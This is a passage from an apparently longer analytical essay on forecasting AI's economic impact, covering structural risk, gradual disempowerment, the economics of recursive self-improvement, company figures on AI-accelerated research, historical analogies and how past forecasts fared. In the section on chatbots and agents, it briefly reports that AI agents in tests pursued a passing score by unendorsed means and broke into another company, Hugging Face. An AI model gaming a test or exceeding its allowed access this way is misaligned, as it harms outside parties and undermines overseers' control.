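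In a 2019 article for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used the term **structural risk** for harms of this kind. They argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody intends harm, and accidents, where a system fails. Both categories direct attention to the last person or machine before the harm, whereas structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people decide. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Railways let armies mobilise fast, so a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised could be at a serious disadvantage within days. This gave each government more reason to move first, even though the trains worked as intended and the officials who ran them did their jobs.

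Historians disagree about how much railway timetables contributed to the war, and ministers in 1914 had other options. The example still illustrates a kind of effect that instructions to users can't prevent. If AI helped one country find another's nuclear submarines, both might feel safer striking first in a crisis, even if each system was accurate and stayed under full human control. The concept's weakness is that almost every event has structural causes, so a forecaster has to say which incentive will change, for whom, and what they would otherwise have done.

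Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests, and people will find it harder to correct those institutions. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and ministries hand over one task after another because AI does them better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind.

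More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so the government has a direct interest in people having well-paid work. If it raised the same sum from a few owners of data centres, that interest would be weaker. Governments that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, and many of them listen little to their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

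Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence because they vote. People whose work had lost its value could likewise keep their votes and own shares in the companies that run AI. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on younger workers, and that a vote matters less if officials rely on AI systems for most of what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying, monitoring and controlling what AI does. Nobody has yet observed a society in which AI does most of the work, so both sides must argue from older cases that only partly resemble it.

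### What holds for chatbots and what holds for agents

The moral version of the use claim, that artefacts carry no values, is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a park bench. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave and train the models to match, so researchers do not have to guess the companies' motives. Pitt could still reply that the values belong to the companies. The agents in the July tests raise a further difficulty because they pursued a passing score by means that no person had endorsed. Their written reasoning looks like the endorsement that Pitt's definition of a value requires, but researchers cannot tell from the transcripts whether it is. The narrower claim, that people must answer for the damage, still holds for both chatbots and agents.

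As a statement about causes, the use claim holds fairly well for chatbots, provided that "use" includes the choices of the school or firm that sets one up. The main exception is behaviour that training gives to every copy of a model, such as flattery. For agents, the claim holds for organisations, because an attempted break-in can succeed or fail depending on how much access they allow. It fails for individual users. The person who wanted a place in the gym class gave an ordinary instruction and could not have known what would follow. Over several decades, competition may also determine how much access organisations feel able to refuse, which would weaken the claim for them too.

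In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defend something close to the policy version of the claim, which would regulate how AI is used instead of the technology itself. They object to limits on which models companies may release, because the methods for building AI are well known, rivals catch up within months, and there is no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government.

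These criteria work well when a criminal misuses a chatbot, because the criminal, not the developer, does the harm. They give much less protection to a developer whose own agents break into another company. That harm has already happened, the developer is directly responsible, and a legislature could use its ordinary process to pass rules on how to run such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now support standards for how AI companies organise and supervise their work.

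Rules on users are not enough for agents, and it matters when other rules start to apply. Draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India would have banks classify models by their autonomy and the actions they can take, and keep the ability to switch them off. The guidance would cover a bank's own agents from the first day of use. A declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway announced in September 2026 calls for compulsory tests before release and a ban on selling systems that fail them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so such a rule would also have to cover how developers run the tests.

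## Judging whether AI that does research breaks the pattern

Every technology in the earlier comparisons, from the hand axe to the computer, depended on people to invent the next one. A steam engine could pump a mine dry but could not design a better engine, so the pace of invention depended on how many people worked on it and how well they worked. If AI could do the whole job of a researcher, companies could get more researchers by buying more computers, and those AI researchers could design more capable AI. Computer scientists call this loop recursive self-improvement. If the loop became strong enough, the decades that steam and electricity needed would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

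### Inventions that help people invent

Some earlier inventions did speed up invention. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches described one of them, hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields more than ordinary corn. A hybrid that did well in Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. Iowa farmers increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from 10 percent in 1936 to 90 percent about four years later. Alabama reached 10 percent about a decade later than Iowa, largely because seed companies went to the most profitable markets first.

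Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued in 2018 that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, is a method of inventing as well as a general-purpose technology. They sorted AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, rule-based reasoning and learning systems. From about 2009, research that applied learning systems in other fields grew rapidly. Scientists evidently found the method useful, but the number of papers doesn't show whether it helped them make more discoveries.

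A method of inventing makes each researcher more productive without adding researchers. If a better microscope makes 100 biologists 20 percent more productive, they do the work of 120, and their output stays at that level until somebody invents another instrument. An AI system that did a biologist's whole job would in effect add researchers, because a company could run a thousand copies of it. If the system could also do AI research, some copies could work on its successor.

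### Population and invention since one million BC

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer tested whether more people produce faster technological progress. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that others can copy it freely, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. For most of history, better techniques mainly fed more people, as they did in the valley that took up farming. On these assumptions, a larger population should grow faster.

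Kremer's figures fit this prediction well until recently. They show the population rising from about 125,000 in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 3 billion in 1960. Annual population growth rose from about 0.0003 percent to about 2 percent over the same period. Growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out. The order matches the regions' land areas, and so probably their early populations. But there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

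When a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, its curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Within a decade, population growth had begun to slow, because people in richer countries were having fewer children.

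That slowdown broke Kremer's loop, since higher output no longer produced more potential inventors. AI could restore the loop if companies can spend their income on computers that do research. Kremer's data support the claim that growth can accelerate when higher output leads to more researchers, but they can't show that AI will meet that condition.

The data are also poor. Population figures for one million BC are guesses, and historians disagree widely even about the population in AD 1. The earliest growth rates are averages between figures hundreds of thousands of years apart, so they hide any booms and collapses in between. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that slow growth followed by one abrupt change around the Industrial Revolution is also plausible.

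### Hanson's three eras

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson interpreted the history of world economic growth as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and estimated how long the economy took to double in each.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

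If growth sped up by another factor of 144 to 246, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. However, this estimate starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which comes from Hanson's fitted curve, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. In a 2008 article he used about 15 years. The jump from farming to industry then shrinks to a factor of 61, and the next doubling time could be between three weeks and three months.

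Three eras give only two jumps, which is too few to show how large such jumps usually are or whether another will come. The figures for foragers also depend on the same population guesses as Kremer's. Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. His series contains no evidence that AI would cause the next jump, so anyone who expects it to needs separate evidence about how AI affects research.

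### The growth condition

Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = d · R^a · A^(1−b)

A is the stock of ideas, or how good a technology is, and R is research effort. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent b measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. The d on the right is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, d · R^a · A^(−b).

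When humans do the research, R depends on how many people a society trains and pays. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b), so growth accelerates if a exceeds b and slows if b exceeds a. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take when the first takes a year.

| Doubling | a − b = 0.5 | a = b | a − b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
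| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 0.71 years | 1 year | 1.41 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Fifth | 0.25 years | 1 year | 4 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. That is physically impossible, so some limit would have to change the exponents first. In the last case, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

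In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly ideas become harder to find. American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not risen. They calculated that the growth each researcher produces halves about every 13 years. If a is 1, their figures imply that b is about 3.1 for the American economy, so growth would slow even if R rose in proportion to A. For computer chips, b is only about 0.2. Keeping up the pace of improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chips improved so much over that period that b is still far below a. Growth can therefore accelerate despite falling research productivity, depending on which technology A describes.

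Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described another obstacle in a 2017 paper. If research consists of tasks that all have to be done, the slow ones limit how fast the research can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 for writing code, 30 for running experiments and 20 for deciding what to try. If AI writes code ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. Even if AI writes code instantly, the project still takes 50. When tasks depend on one another in this way, runaway growth is possible only if AI also speeds up the other tasks.

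### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

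When A grows steadily, a/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have roughly tripled each year, which gives an a/b of 1. At that value, progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, so research effort must rise by at least about 15 percent per point for progress to accelerate.

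Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. This followed a 16-point improvement since early 2025, when estimates of the benefit were not clearly above zero, so the gain is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think even this is too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

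The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on uncertain inputs. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, a/b would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below their estimate of the gain. If research effort grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 percent. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so effort may be growing faster than they assumed. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

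A temporary acceleration is also possible. In one of their models, training a system involves two processes, and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If each process needs 50 units of compute and AI cuts one to 5, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI cut that process to zero, the other 50 units would remain. Someone who observed only the first improvement could mistake this acceleration for the start of an explosion.

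### What the companies report

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area of the work had reached full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains would require the system to also find the problem and put the solution into use. If the shares measure time, the other 74 percent would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times even if everything Claude leads took no time. AI also helps with most of that 74 percent, so the real gain could be larger, but the scale doesn't measure it.

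OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Each experimenter was running more experiments than ever, although computing power had grown too. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

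Such figures measure activity better than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also presented internal evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. Tom's Hardware points out that it did not separate the loop's contribution from that of computing power, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

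METR has since made an outside estimate, for which its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.9 times, based on Anthropic's own index of test results, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

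This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors go faster. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 1.9 supports METR's earlier objection (2026) that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects.

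Even a reliable estimate of 1.9 would not show that the loop is self-sustaining. A company that gives every researcher a good coding agent may double its pace once and then stay at the new level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a one-time speedup from self-amplification using a model where the outcome depends on whether feedback grows faster than the difficulty of research. Progress can be rapid without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

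### Research without a score to improve

AI agents do best at research when a computer can check the result. Developers have used them to speed up the training of small language models, where a program can measure the effect of each change within minutes. Even there, the gains may run out. Human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further one percent increase in speed took about 16 hours of human work. It then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and The Decoder reported that their contributions were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples.

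Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

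In each run, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agent added caveats to its findings instead of changing its approach. Its own reviews never recommended accepting either paper. Nearly all of these failures recurred in a second test on one of the questions, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software.

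Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, had already argued publicly that AI's effects will be slow, so they had a stake in the results, just as the companies have a stake in impressive figures about their products. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, Kirgis and colleagues agree with OpenAI that agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to pursue. In the 100-day project, agents would save most of the 50 days of coding but little of the 20 days of deciding what to try.

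### Narayanan's exception

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that his framework of slow diffusion is correct unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones. The framework therefore can't be evidence that no discontinuity will come.

He also doubts, for separate reasons, that recursive self-improvement would bring sudden economic change. A company might claim to have achieved it when a model tries many small changes and keeps those that work, or it might wait until AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to AI research. He expects the first kind to make models faster and cheaper to run, but not to give them humanlike creativity, which nobody knows how to measure. He admits that his explanations of why AI lacks creativity are hypotheses.

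His other reason, which also underlies his four stages, is that much of what slows progress lies outside the laboratory. Medical trials, for instance, can take 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI finds the drug. Hybrid corn is a similar case, because breeders had a general method but still had to develop and test seed for Alabama.

This argument is strong for medicine and most of the economy. It is weaker for activities that don't depend on trials or slow adopters. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. The same is true of hacking, since the attacker knows at once whether an attempt worked. A self-sustaining loop might therefore transform hacking within months while hospitals change little. Even if Narayanan is right that no event in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, governments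 could have very little time to prepare for more capable attackers.

### Measurements that could settle it

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. The most important missing number is how much extra research a more capable model makes possible when everything else stays the same. Knowing how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI agents would help in estimating it, but no company has published this. Estimates of a/b and of how efficiency affects capability already exist, though they need better data.

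A company could run a randomised trial to measure how much a better model adds to research effort. It would give some research teams its newest model and others a model five index points weaker, with the same computing budget. If each point adds 9 percent to research effort, the teams with the newer model should get about 1.5 times as much done. At 15 percent, the threshold in the main calibration, they should get more than twice as much done. The trial would have to run long enough for teams to finish projects, and the company should measure success by the improvements it uses in its next model, not by lines of code. Teams would also have to keep their improvements to themselves until the end, or those with the weaker model would benefit from the other teams' work.

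Companies would need to repeat the trial with each generation of models, because the gain per point seems to be rising and the remaining improvements may become harder to find. They would also need to publish the results together with how much their computing power and staff had grown. A trial inside one company could still miss part of the loop. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even when none would be self-amplifying alone.

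To find out whether an acceleration is broad or narrow, outsiders could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with many more unpublished papers, from biology and economics as well as AI, and with reviewers who don't know which papers came from agents. If the gain per point stayed above the threshold for several generations and agents also began to produce papers that experts accept, forecasters would have good reason to stop using electricity to predict the pace of research. If agents improved only at tasks with an automatic score, the case for a break would apply only to fields that have such scores.

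## Combining several comparisons and checking the forecast

A forecaster who compares AI to electricity will usually predict a large gain after a long delay, while one who compares it to the laser will predict neither. Using several comparisons makes it easier to see how much a forecast depends on the choice of comparison. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught this method to American officials and published it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They wrote mostly about wars, epidemics and budgets, but the method also suits technologies.

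### Neustadt and May's procedure

According to getAbstract's summary of the book, analysts should begin by separating what they know from what is unclear, and both from what they merely presume. For the comparison between AI and electric motors, the result might look like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Motors went from 5 to 53 percent of American factory power between 1899 and 1919 | How many working hours now involve AI | Firms must redesign their work before AI pays off |
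| About a fifth of American firms used AI in mid-2026 | Whether AI has raised productivity growth yet | AI cannot do most of the redesigning itself |
| Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s | How much of that surge came from motors | Wages and investment will again favour reorganisation |

Forecasts of a long delay depend mainly on the presumptions in the right-hand column. Neustadt and May suggested asking people what odds they would accept on each one. Two colleagues who both call something "likely" may discover that one means 55 percent and the other 95 percent.

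The next step is to list similarities and differences. An article on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation describes how President Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a closer comparison. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote a memo about it, but he focused on the differences and concluded that the comparison did not hold. A list of similarities would have included an enemy with wide local support and a public at home that could tire of the war.

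Analysts should then add cases that suggest a different outcome. In early 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. But the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far milder than that of 1918, and many outbreaks that people feared had never happened. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of a rare paralysing illness among recipients, and the pandemic never came.

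One of the government's medical advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked what new information would make officials change course, for example by storing the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody gave him a proper answer. Neustadt and May made "Alexander's question" part of their method. Somebody who compares AI with electricity should say what we would observe if the comparison held, and by when. According to Honest History's *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May's last chapter asks readers to keep comparing the present with the past and the future, which means checking more than once.

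### Choosing only technologies that succeeded

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton objects that histories of technology are mostly histories of invention. They record when successful technologies first appeared but leave out the many inventions that failed and the old techniques people kept using. For example, the German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks, relied on more than a million horses. Edgerton also insists on comparing a technology with the best available alternative, since something everybody uses may be only slightly better than what it replaced.

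Leaving out the failures can distort a forecast badly. Suppose experts once expected great things of twenty inventions, but only five succeeded, each adding one percentage point to annual growth, and the other fifteen added nothing. A forecaster who averages only the five that people remember will expect one point from the next promising invention, four times the quarter point they would get by averaging all twenty.

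Asking where the list of cases came from can reveal this fault. A list drawn up in advance is best. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade these forecasts in 2002, and it judged about 80 percent of those on computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. So failure was common even among technologies that well-informed people expected to succeed, though the record for computing gives some encouragement to optimists about AI.

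A forecaster can also draw on too few of the successes. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification a good example but warns against relying on it alone, and would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity grew fast for a generation after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. The post-war case also matters for testing forecasts, because if productivity can boom without a radical invention, a boom in the 2030s would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

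### Choosing the date that gives the wanted lag

Neustadt and May recommend asking "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?", which they call the Goldberg Rule. Telling the story from its beginning makes it harder for an analyst to pick a convenient starting point. The economic benefits of computers became visible in American statistics around 1995. That was 49 years after engineers unveiled ENIAC, an early electronic computer, 24 years after the first microprocessor and 14 years after IBM's personal computer. Adding these lags to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would put AI's visible benefits in 2071, 2046 or 2036.

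To fix this, a forecaster can calculate the result from every defensible starting date and compare events at similar stages of each technology's development. ENIAC corresponds better to the first AI programs of the mid-1950s than to ChatGPT, and counting 49 years from those programs leads to around 2005, when AI had no visible effect on productivity. If a forecast changes by decades depending on the starting event, its author should publish the whole range or explain why one event is the right choice.

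### Letting an image replace a mechanism

*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a judge, a pollutant and the new electricity. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Analogies may be unavoidable, and Maas does not reject them, but he warns that choosing one hides the others and that each favours different rules. For example, people who call data "oil" tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while those who call it "labour" give rights to the people who produce it.

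Metaphors have a limited effect on their audience. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures, though most of the second group still preferred policing.

Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) goes further than Maas and argues for distrusting any article that calls AI "just like" something older, on the grounds that deep learning is a fundamentally new concept. This rule is too strong for forecasters, since a new thing can still share one causal mechanism with an old one. The post also mentions that electronic computers eliminated the jobs of human "computers", who were paid to do sums, but that this was a tiny part of the machines' effect on work. A forecast that treated the machine only as a faster clerk would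 have missed most of that effect.

A simple way to test a comparison is to restate its argument without the analogy and see whether evidence could contradict it. For example, "AI is the new electricity" can become "firms must rebuild their workplaces before they benefit from AI, and most will take twenty years to do it", which can be checked. Pichai's comparison of AI with fire can't be restated as a claim that evidence could contradict.

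### How earlier forecasts turned out

David's 1990 comparison of computers with the dynamo correctly implied that the payoff from computers was delayed. Syverson calculated in 2017 that American labour productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994 and by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. By the end of that decade, the faster rate had made output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But growth then fell to 1.3 percent a year up to 2015, lower than before the boom. The electrical case gave no reason to expect this slowdown, because on Field's figures American total factor productivity grew slightly faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s.

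David therefore deserves credit for predicting the direction. He did not estimate how long the boom would last or say when it would come, so a boom in 2010 would have fit the comparison equally well.

Forecasts about AI itself have often been too cautious. In 2022 a tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent.

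The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the others were on schedule. In the scenario, AI becomes better at programming than the best human programmers in March 2027, after 23 months. At 65 percent of that pace it would take 35 months, until about March 2028. Forecasters who grade their own work may be lenient, and the first year was the least dramatic part of the scenario. But the predictions included numbers and dates, so anyone can repeat the grading.

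### Two predictions about the limits of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in 2025 that are harder to grade. They argued that humans in many fields already perform close to the limit of what is possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as falsified or soon to be.

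Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. When 43 of them returned after training against the AI, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more.

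The lead vanished when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, but it seems to have been decisive in this one. They did allow for minor human limitations such as impatience, and a defender could count slow typing among them. But no political campaign would restrict its chatbot this way.

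The prediction, though, is about persuading people to act against their own interest. In the study's closest test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and conversations with professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. But people often give to charity willingly, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected an earlier test with a £20 bonus. A fairer test would reward persuaders for talking people into the worse of two options, and put enough of the participants' own money at stake to matter to them.

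The effects also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. So the study is strong evidence against the view that humans are near the limit of persuasion in text, but it doesn't settle the narrower prediction.

AI systems have quickly closed the gap with human forecasters. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, a margin that could easily be due to chance. They had won the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, by 20 points. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan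 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions looked only four months ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that humans made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. On some questions, the benchmark gives entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price by August. Parity on those questions may mean only that AI models and superforecasters both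 stayed close to the market price.

AI matching human forecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because if humans are near the limit, AI should catch up and then stop improving. The tournaments also mix geopolitics with company results and science, so a test of their prediction would have to score the geopolitical questions separately and give the human team its own software. Scott Alexander, who expects AI to keep improving, thinks the trend should indicate the answer within a year and settle it within two, as he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026).

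People and AIs that forecast the short term well may still do poorly on the questions in the earlier sections, which span decades and are often conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") in a test about a year earlier.

### A worked range for productivity

Suppose someone wants to estimate how many percentage points a year AI will add to American productivity growth over the next decade. They take steam, electricity and computers from the earlier table of contributions to growth and add the laser as a contrasting case. Each case has a low value from an early period and a high value from its peak. The zeros for early electricity and the laser are assumptions. The weights are all illustrative, and each set of weights reflects a different view of which case AI most resembles.

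| Source case | Early | Peak | Equal weights | Mostly computers | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.01 | 0.38 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Electricity | 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Computers | 0.68 | 1.79 | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| Laser | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| **Weighted range, points a year** | | | **0.2 to 0.8** | **0.4 to 1.3** | **0.1 to 0.5** |

With equal weights, the top of the range is (0.38 + 1.0 + 1.79 + 0) / 4, or about 0.8 points. Over ten years, the equal-weight range implies output per hour roughly 2 to 8 percent higher than without AI. Changing the weights can put the top of the range anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 points, so reporting only one set hides most of the uncertainty.

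Leaving out one case at a time shows which one affects the estimate most. With equal weights on the remaining three, the estimate is 0 to 0.5 points without computers and 0.2 to 1.1 points without the laser. The peak for computers also covers only six years, so it is a high figure to use in a ten-year forecast.

No set of weights can produce more than 1.79 points, the largest value in the table. A forecast of 5 or 10 points therefore needs a separate argument, such as that AI will speed up its own development. If the forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to growth of 10 extra points and splits the remaining 95 percent equally among the four cases, the top of the range rises from 0.8 to 1.3. More than a third of that figure comes from an outcome that has never occurred, so reporting the 5 percent chance separately is clearer than averaging it in.

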